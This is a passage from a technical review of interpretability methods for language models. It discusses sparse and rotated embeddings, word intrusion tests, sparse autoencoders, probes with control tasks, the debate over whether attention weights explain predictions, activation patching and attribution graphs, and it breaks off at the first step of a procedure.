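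The dimensions in both methods still need names. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this step by using a dictionary of the vectors of 3,000 real words, plus 11 vectors for grammatical properties such as being a noun. It then describes an embedding as a weighted sum of these vectors. "Carbon" is 0.79 "nitrogen" plus 0.3 "fossil", 0.13 "wood", 0.11 "global" and smaller amounts of other vectors, including "greenhouse". "Coulson" is mostly "hacking", presumably because of news coverage of Britain's phone-hacking scandal, so the weights also reveal something about the training text.

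A classifier of film reviews that Templeton trained on such vectors is also readable. Its largest weights are negative for the dimensions labelled "dreadful" and "horrible" and positive for "fabulous". The 24th largest is a positive weight for "shall". The top words on that dimension are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it represents a formal, old-fashioned tone, and the label alone would have misled a reader. The classifier was more accurate than one trained on the dense vectors (87.5% against 85.4%). But accuracy on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" fell from 88% to 50%, so the vectors had lost a good deal of information that this classifier did not need.

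### The word intrusion test

Lists of top words are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers test dimensions with a game. They take the four highest words on a dimension and add an intruder, a word that is low on this dimension but high on some other one. They then ask people to find it. Faruqui and colleagues give this example:

naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

The intruder is "identity". If a dimension has a clear meaning, most people should find the intruder, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

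El Zini and Awad's table gives the precision of four methods on this test: 92.33 for NNSE, 41.75 for Faruqui's vectors, 74.83 for SPINE and 75.3 for Word2Sense, in which each dimension is a word sense. The original experiments don't support the conclusion that the field peaked in 2012 or that Faruqui's method hardly works, although the table suggests both.

The figure of 41.75 isn't Faruqui's own. It comes from Subramanian and colleagues, who reran the method as a competitor to SPINE. Three papers have tested it, with very different results:

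| Test by | Source vectors | Length of Faruqui's vectors | Dense vectors | Faruqui's method | The paper's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | four tables | 500 to 3,000 | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 1,000 | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 1,000 | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton | fastText | 3,000 | 31% | 77% | 80% |

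One method thus scores from 28% to 77%. Even the dense vectors range from 23%, barely better than guessing, to 57%. In each table, Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions on which words differed most, and they averaged the accuracy of three judges. Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 dimensions at random and took the majority vote of three online workers. Templeton also used random dimensions and online workers, but left out capitalised words and other awkward items.

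Subramanian and colleagues gave both methods 1,000 dimensions to make the comparison fair. But Faruqui and colleagues had found that 3,000 worked best for vectors of 300 numbers, and when Templeton reran their method at that length, it came within three points of Templeton's own. Subramanian and colleagues had also tuned SPINE for coherent dimensions, whereas the settings for Faruqui's method came from a word similarity task. SPINE probably does produce more readable dimensions at 1,000, but a good part of its 33-point lead may be due to the set-up.

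Of the four scores in the survey, only those for SPINE and Word2Sense are nearly comparable. The Word2Sense test followed SPINE's procedure, but with different judges and a slightly stricter rule for cases where all three judges disagreed. With 300 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the half-point difference between the two is too small to show that either method is better. NNSE scored 92.33 in an earlier test of vectors from a different source, and none of the later experiments included it, so it can't be ranked against the others.

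The test covers only the top four words, so even with a perfect score, a dimension may have no clear meaning for the thousands of words below them. Templeton adds that researchers lack a definition of an interpretable embedding, so the test is a proxy for an undefined property.

### Rotation and retrofitting

If the axes of an embedding are arbitrary, they can be rotated until they are readable. El Zini and Awad describe two methods. One finds a matrix R that minimises f(X·R), where X is the table of embeddings and f is high when words or dimensions have many large values. In the example of "river" and "money", this criterion would favour (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) over the original vectors. The other uses a lexicon, for instance of positive and negative words, to find a rotation that brings words with the same label close together in a small part of the space, so that a dimension there can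 stand for sentiment. Rothe and colleagues, who developed this method, could then calculate that −1 times "hate" is "love".

A pure rotation loses no information because it can be undone, whereas sparse coding loses some. But a rotated 300-dimensional embedding table still has only 300 axes, which is too few to give each feature its own axis if the superposition hypothesis holds.

Retrofitting, another method by Faruqui and colleagues, moves the words instead of the axes. It starts from a lexicon that links related words and minimises

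Σᵢ [ αᵢ‖q(i) − q̂(i)‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ‖q(i) − q(j)‖² ]

where q̂(i) is a word's old vector, q(i) is its new one, and j runs over the words linked to it. The first term keeps each word near its old position, and the second pulls linked words together. If the neighbours stay fixed, the best new position is a weighted average of the old vector and the neighbours' vectors.

El Zini and Awad count retrofitting as a way to make embeddings more interpretable, and in one sense it is, because distances between the new vectors agree better with a dictionary. But the objective doesn't address individual dimensions, so dimension 207 will be as hard to interpret after retrofitting as before. They acknowledge that the usual tests of such methods, such as picking synonyms, measure the quality of the embeddings and don't show where a property is stored. A method for gender-neutral embeddings in the same part of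 their survey comes closer to making dimensions interpretable, since it trains the vectors to keep information about gender in dimensions set aside for it.

### Sparse autoencoders on sentence and passage embeddings

Researchers have recently returned to autoencoders to explain embeddings of whole sentences or passages. Many search systems use such embeddings. They compute a vector for the query and one for each passage, and return the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. The newer autoencoders mostly keep the k largest values in the code and set the rest to zero. Shin and Kim prefer this to a penalty because a penalty also shrinks the values that survive, as in the example above, where 0.8 became 0.3. Their version is

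z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b))), x̂ = Wᵀz + b

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. They trained it on embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences from a model called E5. It expands 1,024 numbers into 12,288 features, of which 32 are active for any sentence, and the reconstructions account for 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. A version with only 4,096 features reached 91.4%, so tripling the dictionary improved the reconstruction only slightly.

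It is hard to tell from a variance figure whether the missing 7.4% matters. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured this more directly in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*. They trained autoencoders on 8.8 million passage embeddings from SimLM, a search model, then ran searches with the reconstructions in place of the originals. Each search scored 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none was in the top ten, and the scores were averaged. SimLM's original embeddings scored 0.411.

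| Active features | Share of variance lost | Search score | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 86% |
| 48 | 16% | 0.338 | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 76% |

The last column reports a test in which a language model had to find one unrelated passage mixed in with nine that strongly activated a feature. Allowing more active features improves search but makes the features less coherent, much the same trade-off that Subramanian and colleagues found with word vectors. At the most readable setting, the search score drops by a fifth, so the features explain only an approximation of SimLM.

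Park and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each feature, and tested the descriptions on people. Given the descriptions for one passage, people picked it out from ten with 94% accuracy, though the other nine were random, which made the task easier. In a harder test, people saw a query and two passages with their features and had to predict which passage SimLM would rank higher. One version used only pairs in which SimLM had preferred an irrelevant passage to the correct one. People predicted SimLM's choice 92% of the time, although they would have got these pairs wrong if they had ignored the features and chosen the better answer. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information about the model.

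Features can also replace dense vectors in search. Park and colleagues built an index that matches queries and passages by the features they share, the way older search engines match words. It can match "cat" with "kitty", and it scored up to 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25, a standard word-matching method. A list of the shared features faithfully explains the ranking, because the ranking is calculated from them, but the descriptions of those features could still be wrong.

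Shin and Kim tried steering, which means changing a feature to see how the results change. For the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators", they set a feature for industrial safety to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about rule changes moved up. For another query about a record for the longest jump, they removed a feature for jumping. Most of the jumping sentences disappeared from the top five, but one about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed in fourth place.

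These are a handful of case studies with no overall success rate. They are also confounded because the steered vector is a reconstruction, and Park and colleagues' figures show that reconstruction alone can change a ranking. A fair test would compare reconstructions with and without the feature.

Some features are also less coherent than their labels suggest. One in Shin and Kim's list responds to the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the Greek hero. Another responds to both "Rosetta" and "Rosemont", which suggests that it detects spelling. Mohammadi and colleagues cite similar criticism that the features of sparse autoencoders inside language models may not reliably detect the concepts they supposedly encode.

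### Where the input level ends

Sentence embeddings make it difficult to say what counts as input. El Zini and Awad already face this problem with contextualised embeddings, which they place at the input level. They say they are concerned with the embedding layer of such models, but one of the main findings they report is that word structure is in the embedding layer, local syntax in the early layers above it, and meaning in the deeper ones. This describes what happens to a sentence inside a network, which is the subject of their processing level. The evidence comes largely from probes, which also belong with the study of hidden states.

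The simplest solution is to name the model being explained. SimLM outputs a vector, which the search system takes as input and compares with other vectors. Park and colleagues' autoencoder therefore explains the input level of the search system, but for SimLM it explains what the network has computed.

The method that Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* is harder to assign to a level. They run a text through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder to convert the hidden states at layer 50 into 65,536 features. Each feature's highest value in the text becomes one number in the text's embedding. These numbers come from the processing level, but Jiang and colleagues use them to learn about the texts, which may come from any other model, rather than about Llama.

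Feature embeddings are useful for finding texts by their properties. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a document about loops, while feature embeddings returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, the features generally matched or beat other search methods on such queries. They did best on texts similar to the autoencoder's training data. Jiang and colleagues note that they take more compute than dense embeddings and are not designed to measure overall similarity.

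For a language model, the input level in the strict sense is just the embedding matrix. Sparse coding might show that the row for "bad" contains something negative and something typical of adjectives, but not how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "This is not bad", because the row is the same in every sentence. The sparse codes also can't simply replace the embeddings in a finished transformer, because its first layer was trained on the original numbers. A developer has to train a new model on the codes, or feed the old one reconstructed embeddings and accept the errors.

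In their survey's grid, El Zini and Awad list sparse, rotated and retrofitted embeddings as interpretable by design. That is correct for a new classifier trained on them, such as Templeton's. But when a researcher uses SPINE to find out what an existing embedding table contains, the explanation is post-hoc, as Subramanian and colleagues themselves call it.

El Zini and Awad also call these methods "model-specific" because they operate on embedding models. But sparse coding, SPINE and rotation work on any table of vectors, so they are about as general as a method for embeddings can be. Subramanian and colleagues even describe SPINE as "agnostic" to how the embeddings were made. NNSE, or a version of word2vec trained with a sparsity penalty, is much more tied to one way of making embeddings.

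Whether the methods are model-specific in access depends on who owns the vectors. Applying SPINE to a chatbot's embedding matrix requires access to part of the model's weights. SPINE is model-agnostic in access, like the omission score, when it is applied to vectors from a commercial embedding service, so it fills one of the survey's empty cells. However, the customer needs a large collection of texts and has to pay to embed them all. For the autoencoders of 2025 and 2026, that meant millions of sentences or passages.

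## Reading hidden states and attention

The embedding of "bad" is the same in every sentence, so a transformer must process the phrase "not bad" in its hidden states. A researcher with the model's weights can record these states and the attention weights for any text without changing the model. Hidden states are hard to interpret because they are as unlabelled as embeddings, and attention weights are harder to interpret than they look.

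### How to train a probe

The first step is to choose a property for the probe to predict and find texts labelled for it. Parts of speech are a common choice because linguists have already labelled them in large collections of text. To study "This is not bad", the property could be whether a word is negated, so "bad" gets the label "yes" in this sentence and "no" in "This is bad".

The next step is to run the texts through the model and save the hidden state of every word at every layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) points out that the model could otherwise rearrange its hidden states to suit the probe.

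The researcher then trains a probe for each layer. The simplest kind is linear:

p = softmax(A·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, A and b contain the numbers that the probe learns, and p is a list of probabilities, one for each label. A more powerful kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more extra layers, which let it combine parts of the hidden state in more complicated ways.

The last step is to test the probe on new texts and compare its accuracy with a baseline. One baseline is the same probe trained on the embeddings, or "layer 0", where the model hasn't used any context yet. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct there, presumably because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that scores 95% at layer 10 would therefore be only six points better than one with no information about the rest of the sentence.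 Another common baseline is a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Edge probing extends the procedure to phrases and to relations between them. In "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", for example, a probe might predict whether "him" and "the hurt man" refer to the same person. The probe receives only the vectors for these two expressions, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model has already encoded it in those vectors.

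### What probes found in recurrent networks and BERT

Researchers first used probes of this kind on recurrent networks. In one experiment that El Zini and Awad describe, Blevins and colleagues trained probes to predict a word's part of speech and the labels of the three smallest phrases containing it. Deeper layers represented the larger phrases better, although nobody had trained the networks to label phrases. In another experiment, researchers shuffled, replaced and dropped earlier words in the input without changing the model. They found that LSTMs used about 200 tokens of context on average but were sensitive to word order only in the most recent part.

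The best-known results concern BERT. Tenney and colleagues ran eight edge-probing tasks on its 24-layer version. Because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, they gave each probe a weighted mixture of all the layers up to a certain point, and measured how much the score improved with each additional layer:

Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

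Suppose a probe on a three-layer model scores 0.60 with the embeddings alone, then 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 as it gains access to each layer. The improvements are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, so the expected layer is (1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05) / 0.30 = 1.5. This is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts getting an example right, excluding examples it gets right from the embeddings.

On this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies (such as the link between a verb and its subject), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing systems carried out these steps in the same order, using separate programs. The 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general order. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over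 most of the network.

The order holds on average, but single sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after labelling it as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organization, here a sports team.

The layer at which any of this happens is harder to identify. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but when a probe could use all 24 layers, it gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow clues are enough for many easy examples, while difficult ones need the later layers. Both measurements are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about where BERT processes grammar.

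The order itself is also open to dispute. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the results but noticed that the tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. When they compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But if all the dependencies span at least nine tokens and all the entities span three to five, dependencies appear to come later. By varying the lengths, they could produce 196 different orders for seven tasks. The apparent progression from grammar to meaning may therefore be partly due to the increasing distance between the relevant words.

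Later probes of BERT have mostly found that its middle layers are good at grammar. For instance, *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) tested whether probes could tell phrases like "day to day" from the same words in the wrong order, and reports that the probes performed best at layer 9 for every wrong order tested.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

All these results assume that a probe's accuracy reflects what is in the hidden states. But a hidden state usually contains enough information to identify its word, so a powerful probe with plenty of training data could itself learn that "dog" is a noun and "walked" a verb. It would then score well even if the model didn't represent parts of speech.

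Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They kept the texts and hidden states but replaced the correct tags with random ones, drawing one of 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary. If "bad" drew "plural noun", it was a plural noun wherever it occurred. The model can't have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They called this a control task and defined

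selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a network with two LSTM layers, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. An MLP got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore poor evidence that it found anything in ELMo that the linear probe missed. Making the MLP's hidden layer much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, didn't help.

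In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe itself combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun". If so, it was constructing a category when it should only have been detecting what the hidden states already encoded.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. These are the results for linear probes, with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors as a baseline:

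| Hidden states from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe is less accurate on the second layer than on the first, and hardly more accurate than on an untrained network. But the probe is also worst at memorizing words from the second layer, which suggests that its accuracy there depends more on context. Hewitt and Liang conclude only that accuracy can't show which layer represents parts of speech better.

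*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks always give a word the same tag, while in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes the control task quite unlike the real one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task is due entirely to the probe, because a hidden state that makes the word easy to recognize also helps with random tags. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states, and the result for ELMo's second layer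 relies on this.

Even if a probe is perfectly selective, the model may never use the information the probe finds. In a transformer, each layer adds to the existing vector, so information can stay in the hidden state long after the last layer that used it. A probe might detect at layer 20 that "bad" is negated while the prediction depends on something else. Control tasks can't detect this because they only test how the probe gets its answer.

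### Probes on large language models

Researchers still probe current models and still use Hewitt and Liang's 2019 check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on models' internal mechanisms, recommends selectivity as a guard against probes that succeed through their own capacity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for a part-of-speech dataset as Hewitt and Liang did, by giving every distinct word a random tag.

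Some newer probes involve no training in the usual sense. The researcher averages the hidden states for texts with a property and subtracts the average for texts without it. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new text is scored by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Such a probe can't memorize thousands of words, but it can still do well by luck or because the two sets of texts differ in some irrelevant way.

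*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses probes of this type and says that its subfield lacks the discipline of the earlier literature. It runs one control with random labels and another with random directions, and compares the probe's score with the spread of scores from each control. The spread matters because a probe with 68% accuracy looks good if random directions average 55%, but much less so if one in ten of them also reaches 68%.

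*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large language models also process grammar before meaning, and reports results that partly confirm it. However, the pattern may not hold for every model or property. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) probed two models with a billion parameters each for the difference between idiomatic and conventional sentences. The difference was weak in the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B and clear from the middle layers onwards, whereas in Gemma-3-1B it was clearest at the input and in the early layers, and then faded.

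These results show that a layer number from one model can be badly wrong for another, though two small models and one property are weak evidence against a general pattern. The Gemma result is also worth testing with a control task, since a property that probes can detect at the input may reflect which words the sentences contain.

### What an attention weight is

An attention weight needs no probe, because the model computes it as an ordinary number between 0 and 1. At each position, the model derives three vectors from the hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. In a simplified form of the notation that Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, use,

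w(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i)·k(j) / √d )

output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j)·v(j)

where w(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose that for "bad" in "This is not bad", the scores before the softmax are 0 for "This", 0 for "is", 1.8 for "not" and 0.7 for "bad" itself. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, which add up to 1. The output for "bad" is then 60% of the value vector of "not" plus smaller shares of the others.

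An attention weight of 0.60 on "not" doesn't show that the model relied mainly on that word. The weight multiplies a value vector, and if that vector is close to zero, the word contributes almost nothing to the attention output. That output then goes through another matrix and is added to a hidden state that already contains other information.

Attention also produces many weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these weights in parallel using different learned parameters. The 12-layer BERT has 12 heads per layer, so a four-word sentence produces 144 × 16 = 2,304 weights, not counting those for the special tokens BERT adds.

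According to studies that El Zini and Awad summarize, many of BERT's early attention heads give most of their weight to neighbouring words, and certain heads specialize in particular grammatical relations. In GPT-2, attention matches grammatical dependencies best in the middle layers. These are global findings about what a network has learned, whereas the dispute over attention is about whether the weights explain individual predictions.

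### Jain and Wallace against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied a simpler design than a transformer. An LSTM processes the text in both directions, a single attention layer gives each word one weight, and the model predicts from the weighted sum of hidden states. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heatmap over the text, as if the darkest words were the reasons for the prediction.

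If attention weights were explanations, they should at least agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and with the change in output when a word is left out, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were around 0.1.

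A model that processed each word separately, without an LSTM, did much better, scoring about 0.65 with gradients on both datasets. This suggests that the heatmaps go wrong because an LSTM's hidden state at "waste" can contain information from the whole review. The attention weight applies to that state, but the heatmap shows it on the word "waste".

They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else in the model fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste" and given a score of 0.01. Moving nearly all the attention to "was" left the score at 0.01, so a heatmap of the new weights would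 have given an absurd explanation of the same prediction.

In some cases, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis, shuffling the attention weights did change the predictions. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients and leaving words out aren't ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words may lower τ. But these two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

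### Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each review. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a classifier that outputs a single score can combine 179 hidden states in many ways to get the same score. The existence of other weights doesn't show that any model would produce them. It also doesn't show that the original explanation is wrong, since a prediction may have more than one good explanation.

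Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On business and world news, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights would have little effect on a model that does almost as well with equal ones, so they dropped this dataset, along with the hockey and baseball posts. For diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

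They also trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights, which is a much fairer test than setting weights by hand. The results partly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. The weights found by hand had been more extreme, but a properly trained model could still have very different weights from the original.

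Their last test asked whether the original weights were any better than the alternatives. They trained a simple model that processed each word without its context, and gave it attention weights from various sources. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
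| original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anemia, the original weights helped the simple model much more than the weights from the models trained to differ. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't establish that the LSTM relied on those words, because a good list of important words would help the simple model regardless of how the LSTM made its predictions.

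Wiegreffe and Pinter reach a similar position. They argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Although their results do not rule out attention as a plausible explanation, they advise caution to researchers looking for the one faithful explanation.

### What later work settled

Researchers have not settled whether attention explains a model's predictions in general. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

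*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that people debating attention as an explanation mostly wanted to know which input words were responsible for a prediction. Other methods, such as those based on gradients, are designed to find this out, so there is little reason to prefer attention. This seems right to the extent that those methods are faithful, which also needs testing.

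Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention helps people. They experimented only on tasks where attention weights agreed with measures of importance, and still concluded that attention-based explanations failed to give people appropriate trust in the model. This result concerns usefulness and doesn't bear directly on faithfulness.

Large language models add a complication that the 2019 papers didn't face. A head's weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere. It usually goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gives the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. A heatmap of these weights would show the marker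 as the most important "word" in nearly every text.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention to the marker keeps the model from mixing information from different positions too much. If a model was always trained with the marker, removing it makes this concentration of attention disappear. So a large weight can matter to how the network functions without revealing anything about why it chose a particular word.

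Recent methods tend to use attention as an input for computing explanations. Eggen and colleagues, who accept that attention weights don't directly determine the output, combine them with gradients before calculating a score for each word. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small network to predict from BERT's attention which words people would mark as reasons. For each token, the network takes the 24 attention weights to and from BERT's classification token in the 12 heads of the last layer. The network was trained only on other tasks, but on hate speech its overlap with human markings reached an F1 score of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods.

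Mihaila chose agreement with people as the goal because tests of faithfulness have their own problems. But the network learns to highlight what a person would highlight, so it could give a sensible explanation for a prediction that BERT made for a bad reason. The training data makes this more likely because it includes only examples that BERT classified correctly. A developer can also deliberately make attention weights conceal which words a model relies on.

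### What observation can establish

Suppose a linear probe on an open model can predict whether "bad" is negated from layer 10 onwards, but not before, and does badly on a suitable control task. Suppose also that a head in layer 9 attends from "bad" to "not" with a weight of 0.60. We could reasonably conclude that information about negation is available at "bad" by layer 10, in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The layer 9 head would be a good candidate for having moved it there.

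We can't conclude that the model labels the sentence positive because of this information without changing the hidden state or switching off the head and seeing whether the prediction changes. Failing to find the information before layer 10 doesn't prove that it was absent either. As Tenney and colleagues warn about probes in general, it may have been there in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

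El Zini and Awad call all these methods "model-specific". The term describes the access the methods need to a model's internals better than the range of models they work on. Probes work on any network with hidden states. Attention heatmaps work on fewer networks, because an ordinary LSTM has no attention weights.

The findings transfer between models less well than the methods do. A researcher who has probed Llama-3.2-1B for idioms can use nearly the same code on Gemma-3-1B, but would be wrong to assume that the middle layers are the ones to examine.

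## Finding features and testing them by intervention

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. El Zini and Awad's survey covers almost no experiments of this kind, but they now make up much of the research on what happens between a model's embeddings and its predictions.

### Copying a hidden state from one run into another

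Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one fact. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), one prompt is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other has "actor" in place of "linguist". A model should complete the first with "linguist" and the second with "actor". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save its hidden states.
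2. Run it on the second prompt, the destination, and record its normal answer.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the hidden state with the one saved from the same place in the source run. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards the source's answer.

A restoration score expresses the last step as a single number. A common version is

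restoration = (patched score − destination score) / (source score − destination score)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it brings back the source's answer completely.

The invented classifier can serve as an example. The positions in the two prompts have to match, so the source is "This is not bad", with a positive score of 0.80, and the destination is a new sentence of the same length, "This is so bad", with a score of 0.10. Four patches might give these results:

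| Layer | Hidden state copied | Score after the patch | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | third word ("not" over "so") | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | "bad" | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | third word ("not" over "so") | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | "bad" | 0.66 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the calculation is (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.80. At layer 5, the information that determines the score is still at the third word, and by layer 10 most of it has moved to "bad". In the experiments with linguists and actors, the position where a patch works shifts similarly, from the subject in the early layers to the last token in the late layers.

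A state can look important or unimportant depending on the direction of copying. Suppose the model stores the negation at two positions in the positive run and needs only one of them. Copying the state at one of these positions into the negative run raises the score. Copying the negative run's state into the same position in the positive run changes nothing, because the negation is still stored at the other position. The first experiment tests whether the state is sufficient for the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

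The choice of metric matters too, because probabilities barely move once they are close to 1. In a classifier with two labels, a patch that raises the difference between the labels' raw scores from 0 to 5 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.99. A second patch that raises the difference by another 5 adds less than 0.01 to the probability, so it seems to do nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested several metrics and several ways of altering the prompt, and found that these choices could change the conclusions about the same model. It recommends swapping words for similar ones, as in the examples above. Some other alterations may push a model into states it doesn't normally reach, though the evidence is tentative.

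Patching also copies the entire hidden state. "Not" and "so" differ in both negation and emphasis, and the hidden states at "bad" may differ in both respects. A restoration score of 0.80 doesn't show which difference raised it.

### Features as smaller units

To copy only the negation, a researcher must first find it in the hidden state. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder like those used for sentence embeddings, but trained on the hidden states at one layer, with one vector for each token in a large collection of texts. "Bad" can therefore have different active features in "This is not bad" and "a bad cold".

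Researchers usually have a language model label the features, as Park and colleagues did for passage embeddings. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) give a language model 10 documents on which a feature is active to different degrees and ask it to describe the feature in at most 20 words. A language model then uses this description to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 documents. The correlation between predicted and actual responses measures how good the description is.

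Because the hidden state feeds into the rest of the network, a researcher can also change a feature and watch the output:

h(new) = h + (a(new) − a(old))·d

Here a is the feature's activation and d is its direction in the dictionary. Setting a(new) to 0 switches the feature off. The formula does not change the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so it avoids the problem with Shin and Kim's search experiments, where the reconstruction itself could have changed the ranking.

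### Linking features into a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs, which Anthropic developed to show how a model gets from the prompt to its features, and from those features to its answer. A list of features at layer 10 doesn't show these connections.

A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's feed-forward parts instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Replacing the model's feed-forward parts with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret.

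For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. They run the original model and hold its attention weights fixed at the values it computed.
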